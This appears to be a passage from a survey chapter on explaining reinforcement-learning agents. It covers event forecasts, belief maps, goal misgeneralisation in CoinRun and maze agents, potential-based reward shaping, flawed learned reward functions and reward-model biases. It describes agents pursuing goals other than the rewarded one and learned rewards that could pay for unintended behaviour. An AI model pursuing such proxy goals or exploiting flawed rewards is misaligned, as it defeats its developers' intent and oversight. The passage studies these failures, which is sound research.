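### Forecasting events

A list of expected rewards tells a taxi's passenger little about where the taxi will go next. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, therefore forecast any quantity that the user can define at each step. If $o$ is that quantity, the forecast for $h$ steps ahead is

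$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1})\mid s_0=s,\ a_0=a\,\big]$$

If $o$ is the reward, this is TRD's forecast without the discount. If $o$ is 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, it is the probability that the event happens at exactly that step. When exactly one of the events happens at each step, and each has a fixed reward, the expected reward at a step is the sum of each event's probability times its reward. The user then sees how likely each event is and how much reward it brings.

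Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD) learns the forecasts after training, from separate value functions for each horizon. Let $Q_h$ be the expected discounted total of $o$ over the next $h$ steps only, with $Q_0=0$. After each transition, the method moves its estimate of $Q_h(s,a)$ towards

$$o+\gamma\,Q_{h-1}(s',a'),\qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s')$$

Each horizon depends only on the next shorter one. The forecast for a single step is then the difference between neighbouring horizons:

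$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{Q_{h+1}(s,a)-Q_h(s,a)}{\gamma^{h}}$$

For example, if a passenger's chance of arriving is 30% within nine steps and 70% within ten, the chance of arriving on the tenth is 40%. Ruggeri and colleagues proved that the estimates converge if the method stores a separate value for every state and action, tries each pair infinitely often and suitably reduces its learning rate. The proof does not cover neural networks.

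The data can come from an agent that explores, because the policy being explained supplies the next action $a'$. TPD can therefore forecast the results of actions that the agent would normally avoid. With TRD's shifted target, a model can learn the single-step forecasts directly from such data, using only one transition at a time. Ruggeri and colleagues claim that this is impossible, which is true of a model fitted to complete recorded futures but not of this one. Learning the forecasts directly would also avoid magnifying errors in the subtraction. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $h=29$, dividing the difference by $\gamma^{h}$ multiplies any error in it by about 21. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 would also remove this problem.

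TPD leaves out everything after its last step, whereas TRD includes it in the final number. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the discounted return that an $H$-step TPD forecast omits can be as large as $\gamma^{H}/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 40 steps, that is about 67 out of a maximum return of 100, so the forecast could omit the main reason for an action.

Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a taxi that picks up a passenger and takes them to a fixed destination. Each move uses a unit of fuel, and traffic stops the taxi 10% of the time. The taxi gets 10 points for the pick-up and 20 for the drop-off, loses 1 for each move, and loses 100 if it runs out of fuel.

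In one state, when the taxi had 10 units of fuel, the forecast showed a pick-up after four or five steps and a drop-off after nine or ten. With 9 units, it showed refuelling between steps 4 and 12 and no pick-up until about step 18. The policy had learned a threshold between the two levels. In another state, the forecast explained why the taxi moved south instead of east. Going east would require refuelling first, while going south led to a quick pick-up and drop-off. But the forecast also showed about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6 on the southern route. A developer who sees this may decide that the penalty for running out is too small, even though moving south was the better action under the existing rewards.

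These forecasts average over every possible future, so a viewer has to work out which events belong to the same future. With 10 units of fuel, the forecast still showed some refuelling because the policy turns back when traffic delays it early on. The method of Van der Waa and colleagues, as described by Ruggeri and colleagues, shows only the most likely future. This is easier to follow, but it would leave out the early traffic jam and requires a model of the environment.

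### Maps of expected visits

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020), Yau, Russell and Hadfield had an agent learn a *belief map* alongside its Q-values to show what outcome the agent is trying to achieve. For each state and action, the map records the expected number of visits to every state-action pair, with later visits discounted. In the key game, the map for taking the key contains 1 for that action, 0.9 for going left and 0.81 for pushing at the door.

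The map $H(s,a)$ learns from the same transitions as the Q-value, using the same rule:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')\big)$$

$$H(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,H(s,a)+\alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a}+\gamma\,H(s',a')\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the Q-values and the learned map both start at zero, and a given action in a given state always brings the same reward. Then multiplying each entry in the learned map by its reward and summing gives exactly the Q-value at every point in training. If this equality holds before an update, the update changes both sides by the same amount, so it still holds afterwards.

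A table-based map needs nine million entries for a task with 3,000 combinations of state and action. Neural networks can approximate the map in larger tasks, but the guarantee no longer holds because the networks for the map and for the Q-values make different errors. Yau and colleagues tried their method on blackjack, balancing a pole on a cart, and a taxi task.

The belief map shows where the agent expects to go but not when. With $\gamma=0.9$, an entry of 0.81 could mean a certain visit two steps from now or an 81% chance of an immediate one. Entries are not always probabilities, since an agent that stays in one place forever has an entry of 10 there. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) make the same point about discounted sums of event probabilities in general in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and prefer to predict whether an event will happen within a fixed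 number of steps. Discounting TPD's event forecasts and adding them up over all future steps gives the corresponding entry in a belief map.

### Can one recover the map from the Q-values?

Yau and colleagues argue that the agent has to learn its map during training, because no general method can recover it afterwards. Their argument has four premises:

1. An explanation of the intended outcome must show which states the agent expects to reach.
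2. Someone explaining a traditional agent after training has only its Q-values.
3. Two agents can have identical Q-values but expect to reach different states.
4. Any given method produces the same explanation from the same Q-values.

It follows that every method is wrong about at least one of the two agents.

The third premise is easy to defend. Their example has two paths, and the key game also works if the right passage also holds a coin worth 2. Both passages then have a Q-value of 9.2. One agent may always go left and another always right, and we couldn't tell them apart from their Q-values. The premise doesn't depend on a tie. Suppose a lift takes the agent to a red room in one building and to a blue room in another, and both rooms lead to the same reward. The Q-values and the agent's actions are the same in both buildings, but the destination is different.

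One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers objected that a counterexample shows only that recovery is not *always* possible, not that it is never possible. The original key game supports this objection. Taking the key has a Q-value of 7.28 and an immediate reward of −1, so the next state must be worth (7.28 + 1) / 0.9 = 9.2. Only the corridor with the key has that value. An observer who knows the rewards can therefore identify the next state, at least when each action leads to only one state and no two states have the same value.

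The second premise is the weakest. If the observer also knows the environment's rules and the agent's policy, they can calculate the map exactly. If they can run the agent, they can count its visits. The same reviewer called this "a pretty easy thing to do" and asked what the map adds. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that answers users' questions about an agent, simulates the future this way instead of using TRD or TPD, to avoid retraining the agent. However, simulation requires a model of the environment.

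The best answer to the reviewer is that a simulation shows what will happen, while the map shows what the agent learned to expect. If somebody breaks the lock in the key game after training, a simulation shows the agent pushing at a door that stays shut. If the map lists an open door as a separate state, it still shows the agent expecting the door to open, which is why the agent takes the key. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) called this mismatch a major assumption that the paper should have stated at the start, and asked for evidence that it occurs in real applications. The reviewer thought it probably does, but the example Yau and colleagues gave in their reply was engineered.

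Even for this purpose, learning the map during training isn't necessary, because a developer who saved the transitions in order could replay them later and get the same map. The argument therefore shows that one needs the training experience, or something equivalent, as well as the Q-values.

Chung and colleagues tested how well observers can predict agents' actions from other information. They trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and fitted models to predict each agent's next five actions. For MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the environment, the fitted model predicted all five correctly 40% of the time from the current state and action alone, and 87% of the time when it had access to the agent's plan. For two agents that make no explicit plan, simulating them in an accurate learned model of the environment worked even better.

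The researchers also painted a random empty tile blue and predicted whether the agent would step on it. For agents without explicit plans, the activations did not improve these predictions, probably because the tile had no effect on reward and so training did not lead the networks to represent it. An observer may therefore need a separate predictor for events that matter to people but do not affect the agent's reward.

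### Expecting an outcome and intending it

The maps of expected visits that Yau and colleagues call "intended outcomes" also include side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a stricter test. An agent intended an outcome if another action would have been just as good, provided that action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. In one example, a surgical robot operates to save a patient who then dies. Guaranteeing the patient's death would not make withholding surgery as good as operating, so the robot did not intend the death.

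In the key game, leaving the key behind would be at least as good as taking it if the door were certain to open anyway, so opening the door passes the test. Losing a point for taking the key fails it, because leaving the key would not become more attractive if that cost a point too. The belief map gives the costly action an entry of 1, the highest in the map, only because it happens first and is certain. An observer would have to compare outcomes and actions to find out what the agent intended, not just look for large entries.

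Another NeurIPS reviewer suggested checking whether the maps reveal intention by building an agent whose intention is known in advance and seeing whether the map matches it. The reviewer's second suggested test was to use what the map shows to change the agent's behaviour.

### When the forecast is wrong

A forecast is *calibrated* if events with a forecast probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. The agent's forecast for the broken lock is badly calibrated, even though it explains the agent's choice.

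Checking calibration requires comparing many forecasts with what happened next. Towers and colleagues checked that the agents played well and that their total Q-values were close to the originals', but did not report comparing the separate forecasts with the rewards that arrived. Good play is weak evidence that the forecasts time each reward correctly, because the agent acts only on the total. If a forecast put a reward at step 5 when it came at step 15, the agent could make the same choices as long as the discounted total was right.

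Calibration isn't enough either. If a Space Invaders agent earns a reward every eight steps, a forecast of 0.125 at every step is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't indicate when the next reward will come.

Ruggeri and colleagues checked TPD's forecasts against the true probabilities, which they could calculate because their taxi task was small. They compared the two in the states the taxi encountered over 10,000 episodes. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the largest error measured as a difference in probability.

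| Event | Mean squared error, chosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, other actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.00019 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pick-up | 0.00010 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refuelling | 0.00004 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.000004 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.00025 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Movement | 0.00049 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

They concluded that the explanations were reliable. The mean errors support this for a typical forecast, but a rare event can easily have a small mean error because its true probability is close to zero at most steps. The largest errors better show how badly a single explanation can mislead. For five of the six events, the largest errors were higher for actions the taxi did not choose. These errors matter because an explanation of why the taxi preferred one action to another depends on the forecasts for both.

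The errors were mostly underestimates. The value functions start at zero, and each horizon builds on the next shorter one, so a low estimate at one horizon lowers the estimates at longer ones. The method calculates the probability that the episode has already ended by subtracting the probabilities of all other events from one, so underestimating those events inflates it. Ruggeri and colleagues therefore labelled this category "terminated/unknown".

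Forecast errors also have different consequences in TRD and TPD. A TRD agent chooses its actions from its own forecasts, so if their total is wrong, the agent acts on the mistake. TPD's forecasts come from separate value functions that the taxi never uses. If TPD gives a 10% chance of running out of fuel when the true chance is 40%, the explanation is wrong, but the taxi may still have chosen its route using accurate Q-values.

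Forecasts from simulations may also go wrong because errors in the model change how the simulated agent behaves. Chung and colleagues made their learned models of Sokoban less accurate, for example by making the model smaller or by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's actions, a change the model could not represent. Predictions of actions generally lost more accuracy when they came from simulating an agent than from a planning agent's own plans. Chung and colleagues suggest that the simulated agent met states unlike any in its training and behaved differently there. For predictions about the blue tile, neither approach was consistently more robust.

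They also warn that a false prediction of unsafe behaviour could lead people to shut down an agent unnecessarily. Because TPD tends to underestimate, people are more likely to make the opposite mistake and leave a taxi running when it is about to run out of fuel.

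## What predicted returns reveal about the learned objective

People who ask for an explanation often want to know what the agent is trying to achieve, and not only why it made one move. Milani and colleagues write in their survey that explanations based on reward give information "in terms of the agent's objectives". The inference runs from "these states predict a high return" to "the agent is trying to reach them". It depends on three premises:

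1. The prediction is correct, so the return really is higher from these states.
2. The agent reaches these states because of the actions it chooses, not by luck.
3. Whatever makes these states rewarding is also what the agent's policy responds to.

An observer can check the first premise by playing out episodes, and the second by replacing the agent's actions with random ones. Neither check tests the third, because a rewarding state has many features, and the policy may respond to one whose only connection to the reward is that the two have always occurred together.

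### A coin at the end of every level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports such a case in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin ends the episode and gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

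Imagine two agents, one that seeks the coin and one that just runs right. On the training levels they make the same jumps and collect the same coins. EDGE would receive identical recordings from both, and StateMask would find that random actions did the same damage to both. Either method would mark the jumps over pits as critical for both agents, which fits either objective. The random actions hardly help to tell the agents apart, because wherever they take an agent, the coin is still to its right. (An agent that jumped clean over the coin would be an exception, since only the coin-seeker would turn back.)

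Now imagine the coin is on a ledge above the start, and reaching it takes a long, exact series of jumps. The agent runs to the right, and random actions never produce that series. Suppose the level has three pits, and a random action at the edge of a pit kills the agent half the time.

| Randomised steps | Average reward | Runs that reach the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| One jump | 0 | 50% |
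| All three jumps | 0 | 12.5% |

The reward is 0 under every possible mask, so StateMask's sparsity constraint would favour randomising the agent's action at every step, and no step would count as critical. A model that predicts the final reward would learn to output 0 for every episode, leaving no credit to divide among the steps. Yet the agent clears three pits in a row and reaches the right-hand end. If the observer trained the mask with a reward for reaching that end, the jumps would count as critical. Importance scores depend on the reward used to compute them, so they can be zero because the observer chose a reward that the agent isn't pursuing.

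Comparing the agent's return with the best possible return would at least reveal that something is wrong. The difference, called *regret*, is 10 on this level without discounting, because a skilled coin-seeker could climb to the ledge. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses regret to train agents and proves that approximately maximising the average return can leave an agent with the wrong goal, while minimising the worst expected regret cannot. If one training level in 1,000 has a misplaced coin, ignoring that coin lowers the average return by only 0.01 points, which approximate training could easily fail to correct, but the regret on that level is still 10. In grid-world experiments, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary ones, although they did not always find the policy that the theory requires.

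### Coins, cheese and keys

In the real experiments, the coin often lay on the agent's route, so the agent collected it without seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right got it in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues calculated a similar baseline by treating the coin as invisible, and their agent also missed the coin slightly less often than the baseline did.

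Importance scores would mislead in the opposite direction on these levels. If the coin lies in the agent's path, taking random actions just before reaching it lowers the return. The scores would therefore mark those steps as critical, so the agent would appear to be fetching the coin.

More varied training levels reduce the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure, then spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* describes another approach, an agent called ACE that kept learning on the test levels without receiving any reward there. ACE turned back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

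Features other than position can also replace the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In the training mazes, color and shape had predicted the reward equally well.

In another task, the agent needed keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. When the researchers tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen. In the training mazes, an accurate prediction of return would rise whenever the agent picked up a key. An observer would naturally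 conclude that the agent wanted keys in order to open chests, and would be surprised when it kept collecting keys it could not use.

### When the critic and the policy disagree

The agent's own value estimates might seem better evidence of its objective than an observer's predictions. Langosco and colleagues tested their CoinRun agent's critic on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. A saliency map highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

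The critic had apparently learned to associate the reward with the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent following it would have stopped there or come back. The real agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The researchers conclude that the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin.

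An observer who relied on the critic would have correctly concluded that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but would have misidentified what it was pursuing. This doesn't show that the critic had a goal of its own. The critic never chooses actions, and it wasn't trained on states beyond the wall because the training levels had none.

Other experiments suggest why the actor and critic can diverge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the actor needs features for choosing actions and the critic needs features for predicting returns. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in agents trained on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared an image-processing network with agents that had a separate network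 for each. The table shows how separating the networks changed the amount of information in their features.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive moments | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

One of their examples is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor can accept or reject a part based only on whether that part is defective. An accurate critic would also have to track how many parts are still to come, because each can bring a reward. A critic's predictions may therefore depend strongly on something that has no effect on the policy.

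Value estimates can still show what the true return can't. On the level with the coin on the ledge, the true return is 0 everywhere, but the critic would probably still assign high values near the end wall. Q-values derived from those estimates would differ widely at the edge of a pit, which would mark the jumps as critical. This would correctly explain a DQN agent's jumps, but for an agent with a separate actor it would only be a hypothesis, to be checked with a test like the permeable wall.

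### Different rewards, same behaviour

Even someone who knew what an agent would do in every state could not work out a unique reward from it. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which actions are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a much less obvious kind of change. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a *potential*, and replace the reward with

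$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is *potential-based shaping*. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0)$$

The last step assumes that the potential is 0 once the episode ends. Every policy's return from the start therefore changes by the same amount, and since no policy can affect where the episode starts, the ranking of policies stays the same.

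In the key game from the first section, let the potential be 10 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards change as follows.

| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | −1 | 8 |
| Going left with the key | 2 | 1 |
| Going right with the key | 0 | −1 |
| Door opens | 10 | 0 |
| Lock jams | 0 | −10 |

The lucky episode still has a return of 8 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 8.9, but the reward now appears to be for taking the key, with none for opening the door. Both rewards make the same actions optimal however one changes the locks and passages, so no experiment on an optimal agent's behaviour could show which one it was trained on.

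Shaping lowers every Q-value in a state by $\Phi(s)$. This doesn't change the differences between actions or measures based on them, such as the spread. But it does lower the value of the corridor with the key from 9.2 to −0.8. The ranking of states by value therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice among equivalent rewards.

A bonus for picking up the key is equivalent only if it is later deducted. Suppose the agent could drop the key and pick it up again. Under the shaped reward, each drop loses 10 points and each pick-up earns 8, so repeating the cycle loses points. With a plain bonus of 9, each pick-up would still earn 8, but dropping the key would not cancel the bonus, so the agent might repeat the cycle for as long as the game allowed. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, potential-based shaping and positive linear rescaling are the only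 changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

The coin case involves a different ambiguity. On the training levels, the same behaviour is optimal whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the right-hand end, but a level with the coin elsewhere can separate the two. Some rewards are indistinguishable because they rank all policies the same way, and others only because the observer hasn't yet seen the agent in a situation where they lead to different behaviour. Langosco and colleagues take this distinction from Amin and Singh's work on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from behaviour.

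*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which ambiguities about the reward function remain for several kinds of data, including demonstrations and comparisons between episodes. Even unlimited data often leaves several possible reward functions. Whether this matters depends on how people use the result. Somebody who only wants to train an optimal agent can ignore the difference between the two columns of the table above, but it matters for finding out whether the agent is rewarded for the key or the door.

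### Inspecting a learned reward function

If the reward is itself a learned model, observers can examine it before training an agent on it. This shows what the agent will be rewarded for, but not what it will learn to pursue. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned the wrong goal even though its reward was correct.

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted neural networks to the true rewards in recordings of an expert. In one grid world, a goal block appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent earned 1 point for moving onto it. The network received one image from before each step and one from after. A saliency map showed that the network's output depended mainly on the second image, even though the agent covers the goal when it reaches it, so only the first image shows where the goal was.

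The researchers guessed that the network output 1 whenever it detected no goal in the second image, and 0 otherwise. They tested this with handmade images. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal and left the agent on the first, the output was close to 0. With many goals, it was strongly negative.

This function was clearly wrong, yet agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a grid with two goals. In that grid, the function gave about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for everything else, so reaching a goal was still the best choice. Michaud and colleagues point out that the function would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, because the agent would earn reward for going to that object.

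A similar result appeared in Atari games. In Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display, which changes at the moment the agent earns a point. In Breakout, the display changes one step too late to be useful, and the learned reward depended mostly on the ball. Removing the score display made the Seaquest reward much noisier, but an agent trained on it still reached 540 points, 58% of what an agent trained on the true reward achieved without the display. With the display, the agent trained on the learned reward reached 712 points, 41% of what the agent trained on the true reward achieved. Inspecting the learned reward correctly identified what it depended on, but was a poor guide to how well an agent would learn from it.

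Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output alike, even though multiplying every reward by 100 has no effect on the best policy and swapping the rewards of the best two states can change it completely. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore simplify a reward function before anyone looks at it. They search for the potential that makes the shaped reward simplest, for example by minimising its average absolute size. In the key game, the absolute rewards in the table total 13 in the original version and 20 in the shaped one, so the original is simpler by this measure.

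On a 10 × 10 grid, Jenner and Gleave hid a simple reward for reaching a goal under several kinds of shaping, including random shaping, and their method recovered something close to the original each time. Reward functions learned from demonstrations or comparisons remained hard to read, which was still informative because noise that potential shaping cannot remove probably consists of real errors. They warn that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so a trained agent may behave differently under two rewards that have the same best policy.

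People can also compare the rewards a learned reward function assigns to different behaviours, instead of reading the function itself. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) takes a short stretch of an agent's behaviour, generates an alternative and shows the average learned reward for each. In CoinRun, it would be useful to compare running past the coin with making a detour to collect it.

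### Reward models for language and robots

Developers of language models train *reward models* to score replies to a prompt, usually by fitting them to people's choices between replies. There are too many possible replies to score them all, but it is feasible to score every reply that is a single token (a word or piece of a word). *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian et al., 2025) reports these scores for ten open reward models. Models trained for similar purposes differed substantially, gave different scores when the question was framed differently, and overvalued common tokens. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human preferences.

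*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this was a general pattern, using 54 versions of the question and a psychological word list that distinguishes *agency* (success, skills) from *communion* (love, friends). For positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For questions about the worst thing, these differences reversed.

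The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words before any reward training. They also compared language models directly, by treating the difference between two of them as a reward:

$$r(x,y)=c(x)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

This is the reward that would turn model $\pi_1$ into model $\pi_2$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $\beta$ a scale. $c(x)$ can be any function of the prompt, because it doesn't affect which reply scores higher. With a version of this score that gives little weight to tokens that are unlikely under both models, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons with a Gemma model as $\pi_1$ and a Llama model as $\pi_2$.

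When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference reappeared and was hard to remove with more data. As in the coin case, the training data did not fully determine what the models learned, and the rest depended on their starting points. However, one-word replies are unusual, so these rankings don't show how much the models would disagree about ordinary replies.

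*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) instead changes the reward model itself, adding a component that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. People can then trace a score back to the features that produced it. This should make it easier to notice when a model relies on something like a score display, but people still have to judge whether a feature will reliably indicate what they want in new situations.

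Reward models for robots make a mistake much like the CoinRun agent's. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, note that researchers often test these models by checking whether the score rises during a video of a successful attempt. A model whose score simply increased with time would pass this test. They therefore collected 1,117 videos of real robots and built comparisons in which the usual signs of success are misleading. In these comparisons, a robot might move without achieving anything, take an object to the wrong place, or complete the task and then undo it.

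The best of the 27 models tested ranked whole attempts well enough to select the good ones. Within an attempt, however, the scores tracked how far the video had played more closely than the state of the task. No model's scores indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment. Someone using these scores to find a robot's critical steps could easily mistake steps that merely came late for critical ones.

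### Changing the environment to separate objectives

Finding out which objective an agent has learned requires a situation where the candidate objectives would lead to different actions. The table shows the predictions for the CoinRun agent under three such objectives.

| Test level | Seeks the coin | Runs right | Seeks the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
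| Coin far from the agent's route | Goes to the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the end |
| Permeable end wall, no coin | No clear prediction | Runs through | Stops at the wall |

The objective "runs right" fitted the agent's behaviour best. But researchers can only test objectives they have thought of, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that others might also explain the behaviour.

The predictions also depend on the assumption that the agent is competent. An agent that runs past a coin might have the goal of running right, or it might have the goal of getting coins but be bad at recognising them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone can't determine how to divide a policy into a goal and a way of pursuing it. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this, and neither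 does choosing the simplest division. Observers have to make some assumption about how rational the agent is.

Langosco and colleagues made such assumptions explicit in a small grid world. They gave each possible goal square a prior probability and calculated how likely an agent's path would be if it were heading for one of them:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path, $R$ is a reward for reaching one particular square, and $\eta(R)$ is its prior probability. The method compares this with the likelihood of the same path under policies that have no goal. For an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, it gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour. For an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was 6.7%. The method can also rank the candidate goals, but in larger environments it quickly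 becomes intractable and sensible priors are hard to choose.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran separating tests on a much larger scale. They trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, and trained most of them again on a second object. They then had each agent choose between two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

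Agents often kept goals from the first stage of training after the second, even when the second object shared no features with the first. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more and were slower to value the new features. An observer who predicted returns only for the second task would miss these effects, because the first object no longer brings reward in that task.

Brown and Young also found that shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues tested preferred the yellow gem to the red line. So we can't assume that agents always favour one kind of feature. A more promising approach is the simple model that Brown and Young suggest, which simulates how an agent's preferences develop during training and predicts its choices between objects.

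A trained agent may also lack a single objective. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers used three distances, such as the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the routes split, to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. They were correct in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would.

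Eleven of the 128 channels at one layer of the policy network tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely action at the decision point in 40% of mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the replacement changed the action in only 11%. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

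This is direct evidence that the cheese's position influences the policy, and it requires neither a critic nor a prediction of reward. However, moving the actual cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so Mini and colleagues concluded that other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

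## Predicting success step by step in language models

A language model that solves a problem in writing is also an agent. Its state is the prompt plus everything it has written so far, and its actions are the next pieces of text, including any calls to tools such as a search engine. Training by reinforcement learning often gives it only one reward at the end, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Without discounting, the value of an unfinished solution $s_t$ is therefore the probability that the model will go on to reach the right answer:

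$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,Y\mid s_t\,]=P(\text{correct final answer}\mid s_t)$$

Here $Y$ is the final reward. Returning to an earlier step is easier than in games because the text is the whole state. An observer can return to any step exactly by giving the model the same text again, unless a tool call has changed something outside the text, for example by sending an email.

StateMask and EDGE are harder to apply to language models. StateMask's random actions would become random words, which would mostly show that nonsense confuses the model. EDGE's fixed weights also suit text poorly, because the steps of different solutions rarely correspond. The survey by Cheng and colleagues, all three of whom worked on StateMask, lists no use of either method on language models and describes explaining reinforcement learning in these models as an open challenge. A search found no later applications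 of StateMask to language-model agents. Researchers have instead developed methods that suit text better.

### Scoring an unfinished solution

A *process reward model* scores every step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that judging only outcomes may encourage faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. But paying people to label each step is expensive, so developers often have a model finish the solution $K$ times from each step and count the successes. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two ways to turn the results $Y^{(1)},\dots,Y^{(K)}$ into a label:

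$$y_t^{\text{soft}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Y^{(k)},\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}}=\max_k Y^{(k)}$$

The soft label estimates the value of the unfinished solution. The hard label is 1 if at least one completion succeeded.

Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of three for £2, and a model is asked what 12 pens cost. The model misreads the price in its second step. The table shows what five completions from each point might give.

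| Text so far ends with | Correct completions | Soft label | Hard label | Change in soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 1 | – |
| "12 pens are 4 packs." | 5 of 5 | 1.0 | 1 | +0.2 |
| "Each pack costs £3." | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| "The total is £12." | 0 of 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

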